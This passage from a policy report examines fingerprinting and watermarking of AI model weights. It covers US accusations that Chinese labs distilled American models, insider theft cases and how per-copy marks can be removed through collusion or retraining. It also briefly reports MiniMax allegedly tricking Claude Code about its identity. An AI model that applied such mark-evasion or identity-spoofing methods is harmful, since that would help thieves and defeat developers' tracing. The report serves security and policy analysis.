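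IAPS also wants officials to study whether antitrust and privacy laws discourage companies from sharing information about attacks. As drafted, the bill would let developers report attacks to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it wouldn't expressly let Commerce pass the reports to other agencies. IAPS proposes adding that permission because those agencies may need the reports, including any fingerprint matches, to decide on sanctions.

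### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that members approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April. They also adopted an amendment from Huizenga. According to IAPS, the amendment moved responsibility from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), puts the Commerce Department in charge and keeps the definition based on querying, so it would not have covered stolen weights.

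The House passed the defence bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), but the vote doesn't show whether the bill included Huizenga's text. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists more than 600 proposed amendments, and members could debate only those the committee selected. One amendment, which the page does not mark as selected, would have given companies a limited antitrust exemption for sharing information about AI security risks. IAPS wanted Congress to consider a similar measure.

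H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it. None of the nine divisions in a later version of the defence bill, dated 8 December, has the name of Huizenga's bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Division E, where he had proposed to put it, deals with the State Department. Congress could still have put some of his provisions under another heading, such as "Other Matters".

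Lawmakers also made a gentler proposal in October, under which NIST, the national standards agency, would help companies counter distillation by foreign rivals (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance could cover how developers should document a fingerprint test before they need it as evidence, though this proposal, too, is about distillation rather than weight theft.

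### Public accusations and what allies need

A government can accuse another state without going to court or following any fixed procedure. In July 2026, for example, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

A United Nations group of government experts came closest to setting an international standard in 2015, when it agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to show that the state was responsible. These statements aren't binding, and the group didn't specify how much evidence a government needs or who should see it. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that international law doesn't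 oblige a government to reveal its evidence before it responds.

A fingerprint match would substantiate the claim that a model came from a particular developer. The experts' warning about territory would apply to a model running on a server in China, because the operator might be a private company or a foreign customer renting the server. Accusing the Chinese government would therefore require separate evidence that it was involved.

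Allies may accept the technical facts and still decline to name the same culprit. In July 2021 the United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft's Exchange email software. The European Union condemned the operation on the same day but said only that it had come from Chinese territory. Every member government must agree to EU sanctions, and a European court can annul them if they lack a sufficiently solid factual basis. European officials therefore need evidence they can show to a court, and an American assurance that the intelligence is good may not be enough.

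A fingerprint has an advantage over an intercepted message because an ally's own experts can repeat the test on a public model without learning anything about American spies. The developer would have to share its secret questions, along with proof that it chose them before the suspect model appeared. The ally should run the test before anyone makes the accusation, because the model's operator could withdraw it or block the questions once accused.

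If the model is inside an intelligence agency, allies can't repeat the test. They would have to trust the American account of what a spy had found, as with any other intelligence, and the United States might share the details with only a few close partners.

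## What happened when US officials cited watermarks in Chinese models?

In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was finding American watermarks in Chinese AI models. The dispute was about distillation through queries to public services, not stolen weight files. It is still a useful test of how technical evidence fares in diplomacy, because the accused companies sell or publish their models and outsiders could therefore have checked them for a fingerprint.

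### The companies' account records

American developers made the first accusations. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Caixin, 2026). OpenAI told the House of Representatives that DeepSeek kept trying to distil its models. It said most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Google published its own report on distillation. Toner (2026) cited all three companies' disclosures in testimony to the Senate in April.

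In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Johnson puts the total at 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, or about 27 a day for the average account, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. The case therefore depends on evidence linking the accounts to one another and to Alibaba, such as shared payments, network addresses or batches of similar questions. Anthropic can examine those records, but outsiders have mostly had to judge from the totals.

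The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, head of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum says the government has information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign groups based mainly in China. It promises to share information with American companies. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

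Anthropic had named the same three companies in February. The government may have had its own evidence against them, but Just Security noted that the public debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted.

### Bessent's watermarks

Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in mid-July. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early the following year.

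On 21 July, Bessent told Fox Business that officials were "finding watermarks of our US large language models" in many Chinese models, which he called "unacceptable". The quotes come from a Reuters report in The Standard, *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. According to MeriTalk, he also said in the interview that the United States could impose sanctions on foreign developers that stole from American companies. Bessent isn't reported to have said which Chinese and American models were involved, what kind of watermark was found, or who found it.

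Bessent could have meant that a text watermark had passed from an American model's answers into a Chinese model, or that an American developer had recognised unusual answers it had planted for suspicious accounts, as in *DAWN*. Either mark could be good evidence of distillation if the test for it rarely gave false matches.

He may also have been using "watermark" loosely, for example to describe a Chinese chatbot that introduces itself as Claude. That would be much weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by American chatbots, and a developer that collects web pages for training will pick some of it up without opening a chatbot account.

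Nobody appears to have published a watermark test of a Chinese model that outsiders could repeat, either when Bessent spoke or in the months since.

Publishing a watermark test for Kimi K3 would have been practical. Moonshot promotes K3 as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would need at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is too many for most individuals but not for another AI company or a well-equipped university. An accuser would have had to release the test prompts, the expected signal, the results for unrelated models and proof that it chose the test before K3 appeared. Once other people had downloaded K3, Moonshot could not have blocked the prompts on their machines.

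The accuser might have kept its prompts secret so that it could use them again, but it could still have shown them in confidence to a neutral tester and published only the result. No such result seems to have appeared.

Bessent's remark was too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. In the January dispute over South Korea's Solar Open 100B, by contrast, Upstage could refute Ko Seokhyun's mistaken accusation within days because Ko had named a model and a measurement.

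### Kratsios's case against Moonshot

The day after Bessent's interview, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models, and had trained its models on GB300 servers that it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. Johnson notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew Moonshot had distilled Fable, and nothing Johnson quotes from the post is about watermarks.

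Anthropic might notice requests arriving by several routes, but it could not easily see software running inside Moonshot, so the claim about that software may come from intelligence or an informant. Outsiders can more easily investigate the claim about servers, at least in part. GB300 servers use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the method Will DePue published in November can show whether a developer generated a model's starting numbers on such a chip.

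Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia joked that if Kratsios was right, Moonshot had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in a record 15 days.

Moonshot probably had longer than that. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, dates Fable's launch to 9 June, 36 days before K3's. Fortune reports that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Fable, so Xia may have been counting from a later date.

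Moonshot could also have completed K3's long initial training first and used Fable's answers only in the last stages. A few weeks might be enough for those stages. However, such a late and hurried use of Fable would explain less of the ability that had alarmed Washington.

### Lists and dates in the September advisory

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models.

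The advisory describes how the companies allegedly got access. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers, through resellers that strip out information about the customer, and through grey-market relays known as "transfer stations". Their software switched to another route if an American company blocked one. MiniMax also allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

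It seems an American company could have found some of these details, such as the attempted trick, in its own logs. Others, such as software for checking whether answers had been tampered with, would be harder to see from outside. The agencies probably combined company records with intelligence, but they don't say which source supports which claim. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list models and skills without showing any logs or test results.

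The advisory came seven weeks after Bessent said officials were finding watermarks, but neither its summary nor its three main recommendations mention them. The agencies may have wanted to keep a working test secret, or they may have decided the signals were too weak to cite.

The agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, mainly to make the answers less useful, but the alterations could also produce fingerprints like those in *DAWN*. TNW objects that innocent customers who came under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it. The Chinese companies' quality checks might also catch the altered answers, which a distiller could then discard.

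The advisory's dates appear to be wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the list includes models that were not yet public by then. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

The connection with R1 is also unclear. The advisory dates R1's release to early 2025. DeepSeek launched it that January, before any of the Claude models on the list were available. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later that year, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions and given the wrong end date. The agencies do not appear to have published a correction or an explanation.

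Moonshot's list has problems too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models on it, but two of them are the same, since "Nano Banana" is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to use it.

The campaigns could be real despite these errors. But without the underlying records, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies made a drafting mistake or misread the evidence.

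The advisory's broadest claim is that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development. The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Large campaigns show that a company valued the answers, but not how much of its model's ability came from those answers. In the spring, Just Security had pointed out that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

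The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role, which a watermark could not have established. They say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and TNW stresses that awareness is not the same as direction. CyberScoop nevertheless said that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice.

### How much of the evidence was independent?

On 20 November, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report. The committees found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They drew on the September advisory, classified briefings, consultations with leading AI developers, and documents and briefings from three companies that use AI models, including Airbnb. They put some material in a classified annex.

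| Date in 2026 | Accusation | What the accuser made public | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic against DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot | Numbers of accounts and exchanges | Account and traffic records |
| February | OpenAI against DeepSeek | A letter describing repeated attempts | Probably account and traffic records |
| 23 April | White House against groups mainly in China | A statement that it had information | Not stated |
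| June | Anthropic against Alibaba | Numbers of accounts and exchanges | Account and traffic records |
| 21 July | Bessent against the makers of "many" Chinese models | A remark about watermarks | A signal in the models, with no published test |
| 22 July | Kratsios against Moonshot | A short description of its methods and servers | Not stated, perhaps intelligence |
| 8 September | Three agencies against six companies | Lists of models, skills and access routes | Probably company records and intelligence |
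| 20 November | House committees against major Chinese developers | A report with a classified annex | The advisory, classified briefings and talks with developers |

The later accusations add less evidence than they appear to, because they may not be independent. If the agencies relied on Anthropic's logs and the committees relied on the agencies, all three could have repeated the same mistake. A published test would have let outsiders check at least one claim without relying on any of the three.

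The Jamestown Foundation found that publicly available Chinese papers discuss distilling the reasoning of Western models. The papers are some independent evidence of interest in the method, but they can't establish that a particular company ran thousands of false accounts.

### Replies from China, industry and researchers

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, responded on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It argued that Chinese models were being released at nearly the same time as American ones and already led in some areas. That argument resembles Xia's and has the same weakness, because a developer can add distilled answers late in training. The ministry said nothing specific about watermarks or accounts, though Bessent had given it little to rebut.

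The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. TNW reported that none of the six companies had responded to requests for comment.

Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that, shortly after Kratsios's post, outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some noted K3's technical innovations. K3 could contain original engineering and still have been trained on Fable's outputs.

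Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories but thinks Washington exaggerates how much. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot itself developed its technique for coordinating groups of AI agents. He expects stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

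Fedasiuk would have the United States impose sanctions for large-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. This would simplify the evidence, because investigators would need records of the false accounts and who controlled them, but wouldn't have to prove that the answers those accounts collected changed the rival's model. A watermark would then be useful mainly for finding campaigns that the account checks had missed.

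American companies disagreed on how to respond. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Caixin, the letter urged officials not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection, and to pursue unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures. Meta then released a model called Muse Glimmer and highlighted the use of distillation in its training.

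The companies involved in the argument had commercial interests in its outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheap Chinese models and would gain from restrictions on them. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and Hugging Face distributes open models. The companies that could see the most about the accounts had a reason to want sanctions, which made independent checks more valuable.

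### What the accusations changed

According to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026), Bessent threatened on 22 July to use sanctions and Entity List designations against covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. The threat came before AI talks that the two governments planned to hold in September, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026).

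Four months after Bessent's threat, the House committees were still recommending that the government penalize illicit extraction. One of the six companies, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), was already on the Entity List, but for a reason unrelated to the watermark claim. The Commerce Department had added it in January 2025 over its alleged help to China's military.

The listing also did not stop Zhipu from distilling, if the advisory is right that the company had extracted billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. The threat of being listed is a weaker deterrent for a company that is already on the list. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST judged Zhipu's newest model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model released so far.

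Moonshot's alleged conduct is a more direct test of whether public accusations deter distillation. Anthropic named the company in February, and the State Department reportedly warned other governments about it in April. In May, Uren (2026) predicted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan would not leave Chinese laboratories "shaking in their boots". Anthropic launched Fable in June, so if Kratsios and the agencies are right, Moonshot distilled it after both the accusation and the warning.

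No court has properly tested the evidence either. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. In a lawsuit, Moonshot could have demanded the account records and had its own experts examine any watermark.

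## Can fingerprints deter insiders?

Unlike a foreign government, an employee who steals weights has a career to lose and usually lives within reach of the police. How much a fingerprint would deter such an employee depends on how much it raises the chance of being caught.

### The chance of being caught and the length of the sentence

In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's summary of that review, *Five Things About Deterrence*, calls certainty "vastly more powerful".

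Much of the evidence shows that longer sentences deter little crime. *Deterrence*, a later review by Nagin, describes a study in Florida that looked for a drop in offending at 18, when young people start to face much harsher adult courts. The drop was too small to distinguish from chance. In Richmond, Virginia, far longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did somewhat better, with arrests about 20% lower among people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence than among similar people who did not. By contrast, a randomised trial found that the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines.

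Nagin suggests that certainty matters more than severity because much of the harm offenders suffer comes from other people's reactions. Someone who is arrested may lose friends and a career whatever the sentence. He also points out that "certainty of punishment" combines several probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after an arrest. The evidence for deterrence mainly concerns arrest. A fingerprint that shows only that someone stole a model does little to raise the chance of arrest, whereas a per-copy mark might lead investigators to the person who took it.

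Gun crime in Richmond is very different from theft by an engineer with access to a frontier model, and even research on ordinary crime gives little reason to expect much deterrence from a small increase in the risk of punishment. One study that Nagin reviews found that young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they became legal adults, but there was no convincing evidence that their behaviour changed. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most but reports that deterrence is a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance. Studies of employees who break information-security rules have had mixed results, and many rely on self-reports.

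Insiders' inexperience may help the developer. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog, quotes Nagin's finding that novices think punishment is more likely than experienced offenders do. Most people tempted to steal weights would presumably be first-time offenders, so they might overestimate what a fingerprint can do.

### Four insiders and their odds

Four employees might steal a model for different reasons. One wants to publish the weights anonymously because they think everyone should have them. Another is leaving for a competitor and wants to bring the model along. A third works for a foreign intelligence service. The last expects to be identified and is willing to accept the consequences, as Edward Snowden was when he revealed himself as the source of leaked NSA documents in 2013.

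Suppose each of them takes a copy that the developer marked for that employee alone. The table uses invented odds. The last column shows the total chance of identifying the thief, either from other evidence or, if that fails, from the mark.

| Insider | Caught by other evidence | Copy surfaces | Mark survives | Mark leads to the thief | Caught with the mark in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes anonymously | 20% | 100% | 60% | 70% | 54% |
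| Takes the weights to a competitor | 30% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 33% |
| Works for a foreign state | 20% | 1% | 50% | 70% | 20.3% |
| Accepts being identified | 100% | 100% | 60% | 70% | 100% |

A fingerprint makes a big difference to an insider who would publish the weights anonymously. Like a state, an insider who weighs the odds will hold back if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If being caught would cost the insider the equivalent of $5 million, the fingerprint raises the expected loss from $1 million to about $2.7 million. The insider also can't control who downloads the weights, so the developer can get a copy and test it years later with better methods.

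The mark adds only three percentage points to the risk for an employee who changes jobs. A competitor that knowingly accepts stolen weights will probably use them internally or retrain them before selling anything. If it does sell access to a lightly altered copy, the mark is much more dangerous to the employee. A cautious employee might be less willing to hand over the file because they can't control that decision.

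The recruit is most likely to be caught through access logs, payments and messages to the handler. A mark adds 0.3 points to that risk because the service will probably keep the copy hidden. An employee who accepts being identified has already accepted the punishment, so a mark does not deter them, and the developer has to stop them from copying the file.

Even an insider who would publish the weights has to know about the mark to be deterred by it. A developer can tell its staff that it marks their copies without explaining how. But some employees will work on the marks themselves, and one who knows the secret questions could use them to train the marks out of the model before publishing it. An insider could also steal a colleague's copy, so that a match would implicate the colleague.

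### Which copies a developer can mark

All these odds assume that each employee has a separate copy, but staff often use one shared copy on the company's servers. When an engineer starts a job, the servers load the weights from shared storage and send only the results to the engineer's laptop. Fifty people might use the same file in a week. If one of them finds a way to copy it, the mark will be the same whoever did it, so the 70% in the table falls to zero.

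RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights recommends keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Giving everyone a separate marked copy would conflict with this advice, and two hundred copies would give a thief many more files to steal. The developer might do better to mark the file only when someone has permission to take it off the central system. Software could change the last digits of some weights for each export, which would take little time and hardly affect the model's answers. However, storing the weights with fewer digits would probably erase the mark, and a thief who copied the central file directly would have an unmarked copy. Secret questions and answers would be harder to remove, but the developer would have to train them into each export.

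Separate copies are more common outside the company. A cloud provider may host the model in its own data centres, a partner may need it on its own machines, and an early customer may test it before release. The developer usually knows which organisation received which file, so marking each copy differently is practical. The mark on a stolen copy identifies the organisation, which then has to work out which employee or intruder took the file.

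Recipients can weaken the marks by working together, and a hacker who breaks into two of them can do the same without their help. Suppose each of ten hosts has its own secret questions. If a thief with two copies sells access to the model, they can run both and block any answer that differs between them. This hides every mark that appears in only one copy. A thief who wants to publish the weights could instead average the two files, which would probably weaken those marks.

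The developer can respond by deciding by coin toss whether each copy gets each mark. With 128 marks, any two copies share about 32, and these survive the comparison. The chance that an innocent host has all 32 is about one in four billion, so the shared marks clearly identify the two that leaked. But five copies share only about four marks. Each of the other five hosts has a one-in-16 chance of having all four, so there is a 28% chance that at least one does. If the thief also suppresses most of the shared answers, even two copies may be enough to make the result ambiguous.

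### What happened after the miqu leak

The best-known case involving a marked model and an outside recipient is the miqu leak of January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a "watermarked" copy of the company's model.

The watermark may have identified the customer, but nothing Mensch said publicly establishes that it did. He mentioned it only in passing. According to VentureBeat, he said that Mistral had made the model to start working with "a few selected customers", so the company may already have had a short list of suspects. If only some of those customers had the quantized version that leaked, the file's format would have narrowed the list further. The employee or the customer might also have confessed.

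Mistral's public response was mild. Mensch joked that the uploader "might consider attribution", and The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to have the model removed. No lawsuit or prosecution appears to have followed, although Mistral may have settled the matter privately with its customer. A commenter on the leaked model's discussion page, *Might consider attribution*, noted that users had converted the files back into a format suitable for further training.

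The leak doesn't show that per-copy marks fail to deter leakers, because Mensch didn't say whether Mistral had warned recipients about the mark. He also described the model as old and said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", so a company that lost its best unreleased model would probably react more harshly. But anyone who looks to this case for guidance will see that the leaker was never publicly named and that the chief executive responded with a joke.

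### Film screeners and printed pages

Film studios have much more experience with per-copy marks. Before awards votes, they send advance copies called screeners to people in the industry. In 2004, investigators used such a mark to trace online copies of films to Carmine Caridi, an actor and member of the Academy that awards the Oscars. Caridi had been sending his screener tapes to an acquaintance in Illinois, who copied them. The Academy expelled Caridi, a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. about $300,000, and the acquaintance pleaded guilty to copyright infringement.

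In this case the mark led to the recipient, and the recipient led to the copier. But identifying the recipient doesn't always reveal who made the copy. In December 2015, investigators traced a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* to a screener addressed to the film executive Andrew Kosove, who said he had never seen the disc. A cloud company could be in the same position if a marked model leaked from its servers.

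Marked screeners kept leaking for years after Caridi's expulsion. Some pirates learned to blur or cut out the marks, and a thief who leaks someone else's disc has little to fear from the name on it. It is impossible to say how well the marks deterred leaks without knowing how many people decided not to leak.

Printer tracking dots may have received more credit than they deserved for exposing a leaker. Many colour laser printers add faint yellow dots to each page that encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. In June 2017, the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret NSA report about Russian hacking. Outside researchers read the dots and found that someone had printed it on 9 May. Many people concluded that the dots had exposed the source, Reality Winner, an NSA contractor.

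According to the FBI's sworn statement, investigators instead relied on an audit, which showed that six people had printed the report. Winner was the only one whose work computer had been in email contact with The Intercept. She confessed when agents questioned her, and a judge later sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. Investigators may also have read the dots, but they could identify her without them.

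An AI company with good records could narrow down a leak in the same way. If its logs show that six people exported the weights, a per-copy mark might immediately identify which export was leaked, but the mark adds little if the logs show only one export.

### How Google caught Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft by an employee of a leading AI company involved confidential files, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied files about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that, according to the indictment, he pasted material into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop before uploading it. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* says this evaded the systems meant to stop confidential data from leaving the company.

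The main uploads began in May 2022. Google investigators noticed a later one in December 2023, but Ding explained it away, according to Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies*. He resigned on 26 December. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reports that Google learned three days later that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. Security staff then checked surveillance footage and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

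By then, about 19 months had passed since the first uploads. Ding was caught largely because he had to appear in public to find investors. A spy who passed the same files to an intelligence service would have had no reason to appear in public.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The evidence included his statements to investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Even if Ding had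 taken a marked model, the mark could not have shown what he intended.

Ding still faced up to ten years on each of the seven theft counts, but on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year minus a day, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Other engineers who took secrets to new ventures or employers have received similar sentences. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme (Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Peter Kisang Kim got eight months for taking Broadcom's secrets and consulting them while working for a Chinese start-up (Department of Justice, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison For Theft*).

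An employee who knew about these cases would expect a sentence far below the legal maximum, so raising that maximum would probably deter less than catching thieves sooner. If Google had pursued the first uploads in 2022, Ding would have lost his job before he could use what he had taken to found a company.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a hidden audio recorder. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. On about 30 September, staff found the device, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although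 he had no authority to attend meetings there.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that OpenAI also used its own models to study the device and work out who had planted it. The company says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. Alfozan, who is presumed innocent, is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

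Prosecutors say they later found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, and AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). They also point to Alfozan's contacts with Saudi officials. His lawyer has argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). A judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors were due to ask a court on 3 December to send him back to jail (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

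Whatever the court decides, the known evidence came from a physical object, cameras, and the suspect's own files and messages. A weight fingerprint would not have helped, because a recording of a meeting contains no weights.

### Secrets that a weight mark can't follow

Recorded meetings and chip designs are among the many secrets that may be easier to take than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers how to protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A model's weights are a single digital object, but these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone can pass on an important one in a short conversation or read it off a screen. The report identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain such insights.

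Suppose a researcher joins a competitor and explains a training method that halves the cost of a model. The competitor then uses the method to train its own model from scratch. That model contains none of the original developer's weights and was not trained on its secret questions, so every fingerprint check should come back negative, even though the competitor has gained something very valuable.

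An employee who is changing jobs may be better off taking ideas than weights. Ideas don't require moving a multi-terabyte file, and a court would find it harder to separate a stolen idea from the employee's general expertise. Well-publicised marks on weights could even encourage the employee to take ideas instead.

The developer can mark documents by giving each reader a slightly different version, for example by changing an unimportant number in a table. This might identify the source of a leaked file, but it won't work if the reader explains the idea from memory in their own words.

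Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means limiting each secret to the people who need it. They say this could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work to protect against the most capable states. Compartmentalisation can also help with attribution. If only eight people know a technique and a competitor starts using it, investigators can focus on those eight, though the competitor may have discovered it independently.

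## Should fingerprinting count toward a security level, or does it mainly serve licence disputes?

Vetting staff, splitting up secrets and limiting who can copy a file all make theft harder. A fingerprint doesn't make the file harder to copy, so whether it should count in a security standard depends on what the standard is meant to measure.

### What earns a security level

In 2024, after interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND defined five security levels for model weights. Each level is named for the attackers that a company's defences would probably stop, and each includes all the measures from the levels below.

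| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, background checks, decoy weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
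| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each one. A defence belongs at the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack it counters. For example, bribing or persuading an employee would probably fail for attackers at SL1 and SL2, but the most capable attackers at SL3 have a 60% to 80% chance of success, so the programme for dealing with insiders starts at SL3.

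One of RAND's suggested measures for SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits the machine's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A thief who compressed each weight from 16 bits to four would still need 71 years. The limit slows any thief who uses that connection, even if nobody notices the attempt.

RAND offers these lists as rough guides, not as a compliance scheme. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker and others thinking nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, the report said no company could yet reach SL5.

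The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, wants American AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

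Under the draft, systems with direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building, with a hardware cap on outgoing data. The buildings must have radio shielding and almost no windows. The AI chips must keep the model hidden even from their host computers, which chip makers have to design in years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues started with measures like these because a company could not add them quickly in an emergency.

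### Decoys, canaries and tainted data

Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues mention watermarks, fingerprints or canaries (hidden alarms that reveal when someone has opened or taken a file).

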